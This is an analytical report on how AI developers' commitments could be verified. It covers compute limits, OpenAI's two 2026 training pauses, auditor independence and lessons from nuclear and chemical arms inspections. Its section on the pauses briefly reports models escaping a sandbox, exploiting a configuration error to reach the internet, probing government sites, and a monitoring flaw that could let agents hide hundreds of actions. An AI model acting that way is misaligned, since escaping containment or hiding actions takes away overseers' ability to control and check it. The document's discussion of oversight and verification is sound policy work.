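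Chips give off heat and draw current, but only while they run. A particle of enriched uranium can stay on a wall long after a plant has shut down, so a nuclear inspector who arrives late may still find it. By contrast, a chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to serve customers. A compute verifier therefore needs sensors or trustworthy logs in place before a violation occurs.

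### When better algorithms need fewer chips

The most serious objection to limits on compute is that algorithms keep improving. Developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a cap that once ruled out a model may later allow one just as capable.

If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will need 12,500 after three years, which satellites would probably still detect. After four years it will need 6,250, which would fit in a building too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that as the necessary compute shrinks, finding hidden sites becomes impractical first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain workable for longer.

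One reply is to keep lowering the cap, but then the verifier has to watch more sites and organisations, including many with no interest in frontier AI. Another is to start tracking chips early. If every new chip goes into a register, the verifier needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That search is easier while dangerous training still needs large sites. Early tracking seems sound for specialised AI chips, but less so for powerful gaming chips, which are already in millions of homes.

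Governments could also try to slow improvements in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, some aimed at secret projects and others at organisations that openly do high-risk work. But a small group can work on an idea without much equipment, and a verifier would have to intrude on researchers far more than counting chips intrudes on a data centre.

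Defenders of compute limits can also point out that better algorithms help the leading companies too. Whoever has the most chips will probably still train the most capable model, so large data centres remain the right place to look for frontier models. This is a good reply if the aim is to watch the leaders, but it doesn't help if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, which smaller developers will eventually reach.

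The objection matters much less for a pause, because a company that has promised to stop work on particular models breaks the promise by continuing, however few chips it uses.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced two pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. Heath reported in TIME on 18 August (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

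The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quoted OpenAI's promise to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

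A verifier would first have needed a more exact promise. The August pause covered only some kinds of training, so OpenAI could have continued others without breaking it. The September pause was broader, but a verifier would have had to ask which models counted as the "most capable". The September pause also had no fixed end. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that the company would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge.

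With a list of the models and data centres involved, a verifier could have combined several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Method | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation logs and bills from cloud providers | Supply records | Whether the chips stood idle, went to other work or continued as before |
| Current readings from the chips | Sensors | Whether any training continued, if the verifier had already recorded what permitted work looked like |
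| Fingerprints of each model when the pause began and when training resumed | Re-running and data checks | Whether training restarted from the same point |
| Separate accounts from the engineers who ran the jobs | Interviews | Whether staff knew of exceptions |

The fingerprints would be easy to produce and would reveal almost nothing about the models. If OpenAI had given an outside verifier a fingerprint of each paused model on the first day, it could have shown later that training restarted from exactly the same version. A matching fingerprint would not rule out work on a separate copy during the pause, so the verifier would still need the cloud providers' records. A power meter on the whole building would be less useful, because OpenAI could have used the same chips for permitted work and drawn just as much power.

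No outside organisation appears to have confirmed either pause. METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, but they were examining its system for monitoring agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They finished a week before the August announcement. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

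One piece of outside evidence fits OpenAI's account of September. The company said it used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The tests found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This supports OpenAI's claim that it tested its security, but it could have done so without stopping any training.

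Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI was right to take more time. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she also questioned whether the public can trust companies to act safely with "a competitor breathing down their neck". An outright lie about the pauses seems unlikely because many employees would have known, but an unannounced exception for one small project would be easier to hide.

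METR's new assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and an evaluator with access to that run's records could probably tell whether the run had stopped. Confirming a pause across the whole company would require access to the records of every other run.

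## Who does the verifying, and what makes it independent

Most verifiers rely in some way on the party they check, or on someone with an interest in the result. OpenAI, for example, decides which of its records an evaluator may read. A verifier's independence depends largely on who appoints it, who pays it, what access it can demand, and who can publish or block its findings.

| Verifier | Who appoints it | Who pays | What access it can demand | Who controls publication |
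|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | The company | The company | Whatever the contract grants | The contract, which often lets the company redact |
| National institute, such as the UK's | Its government | Taxpayers | None, unless a law grants it | The government, within its agreements with companies |
| Industry body | Member companies | Usually member companies | Whatever members agree to | The body's board |
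| International organisation, such as the IAEA | Member states | Member states, in fixed shares | Whatever each state has accepted by treaty | A board of member states; most details about each country stay confidential |

### Auditors hired by the company

The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which may lose a large client by reporting bad news. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also note that people who know enough to assess an AI company have often worked for one and may still own shares that they can't yet sell, and that others may hope to be hired by one.

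Several proposals from mid-2026 would restrict or remove a company's choice of auditor. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, compares them in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), license the verifiers, who would report dangerous models to state and federal attorneys general. Anthropic proposed licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for a lenient evaluator. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom judges the plans by how closely they match its own, but it is right that OpenAI's gives the auditor the least protection. Three months later, the accord adopted an arrangement much like OpenAI's.

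### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. For two years, the auditors of those plants worked under different rules:

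- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported;
- engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The other plants carried on as before. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

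Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator later adopted random assignment.

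An accounting firm that reviews an AI developer's safety framework has the same reason to please its client as a firm that measures soot. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million a year. Assessors would rotate between companies. Repeat checks could also work for compliance reviews, at least against an auditor who falsifies many items rather than just one.

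Other parts may not carry over to AI. Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors, but few organisations can test a frontier model. A company with dangerous secrets would also object to a randomly chosen auditor. A second engineer can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but if two teams test the same model and get different results, the difference may only reflect their test harnesses.

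The Gujarat plants were also legally required to have an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. An honest report that an AI company has broken a voluntary promise may have no consequences. And since the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear whether a pool of money would achieve much without the repeat checks.

### National institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on a company for its budget, so a company can't punish it by cancelling a contract. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But neither it nor its US counterpart, since renamed CAISI, began with a legal right to access any company's models. The US institute obtained access before and after release through memoranda that did not bind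 the companies, according to Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

In autumn 2026 the UK institute lost some of its access to new models because the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with it until US authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British officials, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, announced the restored access the next day. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

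The US government could reasonably worry about sending a model with strong hacking abilities abroad before checking its security. But the episode shows that an institute fully independent of a company can still lose access when the company's home government objects. An institute in Kenya or Brazil would have had less influence in Washington than the British one.

National institutes also aren't neutral between governments. China would have little reason to accept an American institute's word that American companies had kept a promise, and vice versa. An institute isn't always a third party, either. The UK government signed the Paris Declaration alongside the companies whose compliance its institute would be checking.

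### A body run by the industry

Companies sometimes create effective inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a family of organisations that now test cars and medical devices. The owners had good reason to want strict inspections because they had to work near their boilers and insure them.

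Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as modelled on FINRA, the US regulator for brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

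Without that oversight, SAFA would resemble FINRA less than the comparison suggests. US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and is supervised by a government commission. Joining SAFA would be voluntary, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards because he thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

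SAFA's planned work would still be useful to a verifier. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. Clear benchmarks would have prevented much of Wang and colleagues' disagreement over what the 2023 commitments required. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or only set the rules for other verifiers.

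Companies may write benchmarks that they already meet. Critics quoted in the same summary also fear that the standards could shut out competitors, particularly developers of open models. The founders could reduce both risks by giving outsiders a majority on the board and publishing each benchmark before anyone measures a company against it. The possible leaders and advisers listed in the September report included METR founder Beth Barnes and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though the organisers had not approached everyone on the list.

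### How international bodies separate facts from judgment

An international verifier faces pressure from governments instead of clients. Arms control negotiators have responded by having technical staff establish the facts and leaving most decisions about guilt and punishment to representatives of the member states. The three main bodies divide these roles differently.

At the IAEA, inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. The staff may state that they found uranium particles a country had not declared, or that they can't confirm that all its material is in peaceful use. Under the agency's statute, the board then decides whether this amounts to non-compliance and reports it to the UN Security Council. A country may turn down individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general refers the matter to the board.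 Member states share the cost on a fixed scale, so inspectors don't depend on a fee from the country they inspect. A large contributor can still threaten the whole budget, and the United States pays about a quarter of it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar arrangement, with a technical secretariat and an executive council of 41 states. At first, its investigators established only whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, not who had. In 2018 the member states voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible. Russia and others objected strongly, arguing that this was the Security Council's job. The change made the secretariat's findings more useful and gave governments more reason to attack the people who wrote them.

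The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) leaves the most to governments. Its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network, planned to have 337 facilities, that monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The staff analyse the signals and send the raw data and their analysis to member states. Under the treaty, those states make the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the staff can have its own scientists redo the analysis. The treaty has not entered into force, so the organisation can't yet send inspectors to a suspected test site.

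Voting rules matter as much as the division of labour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so a divided council could block an inspection that would go ahead under the chemical weapons rules.

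An AI verifier could borrow much of this. Its staff could report that a company gave evaluators access to a model on 1 March and released it on 3 March, and a board could decide whether that breached a promise of thirty days' access before release. Separating the two roles is harder for dangerous capabilities, because the staff's own findings would be disputed judgments. METR had far more access than most evaluators get, but could only call it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. Governments that disliked such a finding could easily present it as opinion.

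Representation would also be a problem, because the companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China. A board with influence over those companies would need both governments on it, and either might try to protect its own firms. A rule like the OPCW's, under which an inspection proceeds unless a large majority objects, would at least stop one or two governments from voting down an inspection.

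### Access against secrecy

Governments may also refuse inspection when they have nothing to hide about the promise itself. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help a rival to attack. If m is the least that inspectors must see to do their job, and s is the most that a state can reveal without endangering itself, an agreement is possible only when

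m ≤ s

When m is larger than s, the two sides keep arming even if both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had reason to worry that a team looking for weapons would also learn where its leaders and air defences were. They also find it in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that all these cases together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

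The same conflict arises with AI. A complete register of a country's data centres would help a verifier check a limit on compute, but it would also give an adversary a list of targets. An inspector who learns an important training technique may be able to pass it on from memory, and a rival could use it without building a new factory. Companies similarly fear losing secrets to competitors, particularly when their auditor also works for one.

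The usual reply is managed access, which lets inspectors see what is relevant to the promise and as little else as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country under challenge inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. A country that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. Managed access reduces m in the inequality. An AI reviewer could similarly compare fingerprints of a model without receiving the model itself, or read the dates and results of safety tests without seeing how the model was trained.

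Managed access works well for most of the promises AI companies have made. A verifier can confirm that a company ran a shutdown drill, hired an auditor or tested a model before release without seeing its training methods. Managed access works less well for a limit on algorithmic research, because a verifier would have to understand the ideas to know whether they were forbidden. It also works less well when a state suspects the inspectors of being spies, because covering equipment shows them where the sensitive equipment is.

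Verification can still work under Coe and Vaynman's theory. The Soviet Union and the United States could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed to limits on silos that required no on-site inspections. The most promising AI commitments may likewise be those that outsiders can check from a distance.

### What employees may tell a verifier

Outside verifiers working inside a company depend heavily on staff who will answer questions, and the rules about what those staff may disclose can be unclear. In October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

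Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

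Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) carried these accounts and reported that METR declined to comment.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter left out. The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, agreed with the letter's recommendations and promised to go ahead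 with outside assessors.

OpenAI has not published what the breach was. That may be proper in a personnel matter, but it leaves outsiders without enough evidence to settle who is right. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though for a narrower assignment than METR had wanted.

If OpenAI's account of the dispute is true, companies need a way to discipline staff who mishandle secrets during an outside investigation, but if the researchers are right, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for cooperating with a verifier. Written rules agreed before the investigation would help in either case. They could list what staff may share with the verifier, name someone who can quickly approve sharing anything else, and require the company to tell the verifier if it disciplines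 anyone over those contacts. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

### Where an international AI verifier stands

The twenty countries' September 2026 request to UN members is the closest any group of governments has come to proposing an international AI verifier, but it didn't create a verifier or specify what one would check.

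Ten founding members, including the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. The members run joint exercises to compare ways of testing models, which could eventually let one institute accept another's results. But the network has no power to demand a model from a company or to decide whether a company has kept a promise, and China isn't a member.

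*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would turn such a network into a verifier. The institutes would audit models, information security and company governance above a set level of training compute, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their workload would depend greatly on that threshold, which varies ten-thousand-fold across the proposals the paper reviews, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The paper also quotes the UK institute's warning that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe, which would make a decision to allow development harder to defend than a decision to pause it.

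China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country signed in July.

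WAICO's planned work is mostly training, technical cooperation and help for developing countries. RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of this is verification. A Chinese state television report, carried in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), said membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, and inspections might well count as a constraint. WAICO could still influence how commitments are written, since a verifier needs shared standards, but its members have not agreed to let it check anything.

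Of these bodies, SAFA is the most likely to affect how anyone checks existing company promises, because it plans to specify what those promises require. It would also be the least independent from the companies, and it is not an intergovernmental body.

The UK wants to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and he plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has rejected technology executives' calls for a coordinated global approach and said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". His administration has softened on some points. It restored British access to the models, and its AI task force told developers to report security incidents, but neither step commits the United States to admitting an international inspector.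 Without American consent, an international body could still collect public documents, satellite images and chip records, but it would need the companies' goodwill to see inside most of the leading laboratories.

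## Arms treaties with inspections

Governments have admitted arms inspectors for decades, leaving a long record of what inspectors confirmed and what they missed. Most of the promises they checked were legally binding, and many of the inspectors had more access than AI companies usually offer. Outsiders checking a voluntary promise would therefore probably achieve less than arms inspectors did.

### Iraq

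Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons, and later accepted IAEA safeguards. During the 1980s, inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where they counted the uranium fuel for its research reactors and always found it there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb elsewhere on the site and at several places Iraq had never declared.

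The inspectors had made no mistake under their own rules. Safeguards at the time focused on declared material, and inspectors normally saw only the parts of the site that held it. The agency could in principle ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and governments with spy satellites rarely told it where to look.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could now go anywhere. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. This time governments gave the inspectors satellite photographs and information from an Iraqi engineer who had defected. In June, inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying uranium enrichment machines away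 from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found papers on the design of the bomb, and Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand documents back.

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons mainly by comparing the country's imports with its civilian needs. In the late 1980s Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes was missing. UNSCOM kept asking, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but still denied putting them into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with these agents.

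In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons, with no inspectors present and few usable records. It had largely done what the Security Council ordered, but in a way that nobody could verify.

UN inspectors returned in November 2002. The following March the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and the American-led search that followed found no revived programme or stockpiles, only old munitions. The inspectors had been right where the intelligence agencies were wrong, a reversal of the 1980s. They had gained the right to go anywhere, and years of earlier work inside the country had taught them what to look for.

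### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that September. The IAEA's members promptly asked for a check that the country's list of nuclear installations and material was complete, according to the agency's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*.

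The treaty did not require South Africa to disclose a bomb programme that it had already ended, and the government said nothing about it for eighteen months. Waldo Stumpf, head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The inspectors suspected a programme anyway, because South Africa had a large store of weapon-grade uranium metal. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. His government then invited the agency to every site involved, as *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a study of three such cases, recounts.

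The hardest question was how much weapon-grade uranium South Africa had ever made. Its pilot enrichment plant had closed in 1990, so the inspectors had to work backward. Enrichment only sorts uranium, so all the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave it either in the enriched product or in the waste, known as tails:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

Suppose a plant's records show that it took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, so the feed contained 711 kg of it. The tails weigh 99.6 tonnes and are 0.35% uranium-235, so they hold about 349 kg. The other 362 kg must be in the enriched product, and a country that can show inspectors only 300 kg must account for the missing 62 kg. But if the tails were actually 0.34% uranium-235, the product contains about 10 kg more uranium-235 than the inspectors calculated, which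 is two-fifths of a significant quantity.

von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe a job that took months and depended on wide cooperation from the South Africans, who had to open closed plants and produce old operating records. After de Klerk's announcement, von Baeckmann and colleagues add, the agency enlarged the team with nuclear weapons experts. Its early calculations for the pilot plant left an apparent discrepancy. After more work on the records, it concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made, and that nothing suggested an incomplete inventory.

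This was good evidence but not proof, because the records came from South Africa and officials had already destroyed the bomb designs. The plant's operators had kept their logs to run the plant, not to persuade inspectors, and forging years of them without a contradiction would be very hard. AI developers also keep logs of their chips' activity. Promising to preserve these logs would take little effort now and could let a later verifier reconstruct training that nobody was monitoring at the time.

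### How these cases changed the rules

PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from a US government laboratory, traces the Additional Protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The IAEA first used its existing powers when its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in 1992 and told countries to hand over the designs of new facilities before building them. The next year the agency began testing other methods, such as swabbing surfaces for uranium particles. Some of these needed more legal authority than the old agreements gave, and the board approved the protocol in 1997, which provided that authority.

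A country that accepts the protocol has to:

- describe every building on each nuclear site, including those without nuclear material;
- report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts;
- let inspectors into any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection.

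Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to list the buildings at Tuwaitha where its scientists were working on the bomb, and either admit their purpose or lie about it. An inspector who had come to count fuel could have asked to see one of them that afternoon. The protocol helps less with a laboratory far from any declared site. Inspectors can ask to go there to resolve a question or take samples, but they need a reason to choose that building over any other in the country.

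South Korea's first report under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, in August 2004, disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. No defector or satellite had exposed the experiments. The protocol required the government to report more than before, and the government knew that inspectors might check its report. But the protocol applies only to countries that agree to it. More than 140 have, and a country can later stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

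### Chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, promise never to make or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they have. They declare their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction. At the large destruction plants, inspectors lived nearby for years and checked shells and containers as they went in.

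The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that members had irreversibly destroyed all 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017, and the United States finished last. Both finished years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2007 deadline, which could be extended only to 2012. Even so, this is probably the largest disarmament that an international body has ever verified item by item.

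In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, repeats the charge and also accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the convention forbids. Britain is not neutral, but its statement says OPCW staff had approved the methods of the Ukrainian investigation it relies on.

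Members with suspicions like these can request a challenge inspection, which is very hard for the accused country to block, but none has ever done so. The accuser needs enough intelligence to name the right building. It also risks embarrassment if the building is empty, and the accused country may request a challenge inspection in return. Most inspections are of ordinary chemical plants that members have declared. In its statement, Britain welcomed a return to 241 of these inspections in the 2027 budget.

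### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. The month before, rockets carrying sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and AP (2026) describes the decision to join as a way to ward off air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. In 2014, during a civil war, ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals and all 27 facilities have been destroyed.

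The same report, from May 2026, states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". OPCW staff have been pointing out problems with it since 2014. They have resolved seven of the 26 issues they raised, and the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The inspectors knew the declaration was unreliable, but they could not establish what was missing or where it was while President Bashar al-Assad controlled their access.

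In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither. OPCW members suspended some of its rights in April 2021, but Syria still did not produce the weapons. The government continued to say that it had had no active programme since 2014. A British diplomat told the Security Council that later discoveries had proved this false, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

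Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW already had information about more than 100 suspect locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20, taken samples and interviewed former weapons experts. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location near Aleppo, and security threats forced the staff to leave the country in March 2026. When they returned, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

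The bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The new government says it also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. France warned the Security Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame and had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). But the new Syrian government, which would have to answer for the weapons, agrees with the OPCW that they are Assad's.

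Syria regained its rights in July 2026, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The original terms required Syria to first do everything the council had asked for in 2020, but in November 2025 the members relaxed that rule so that the council could take progress into account. Restoring Syria's rights rewarded a cooperative government before it had finished the work, which seems sensible because the new leaders had inherited the breach.

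In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The bombs were in a category that covers unfilled munitions, so Syria destroyed casings, not nerve agent. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) adds that Syria had since found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, reports that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Inspectors are still finding suspected weapons equipment nearly two years after Assad's fall, even with a willing government and a specific list of suspect places.

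### When the parties inspect each other

To verify their nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own inspectors to the other country instead of using a third party. These inspectors had strong reason to be strict.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's eliminations. American inspectors also monitored the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made a permitted missile with a very similar first stage, so the inspectors had to check that no SS-20s were being shipped as the permitted missile.

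The Soviet count was incomplete. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it had some SS-23s, one of the banned Soviet types, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before signing the treaty. American inspectors had not found these missiles because they had no right to search those countries for them.

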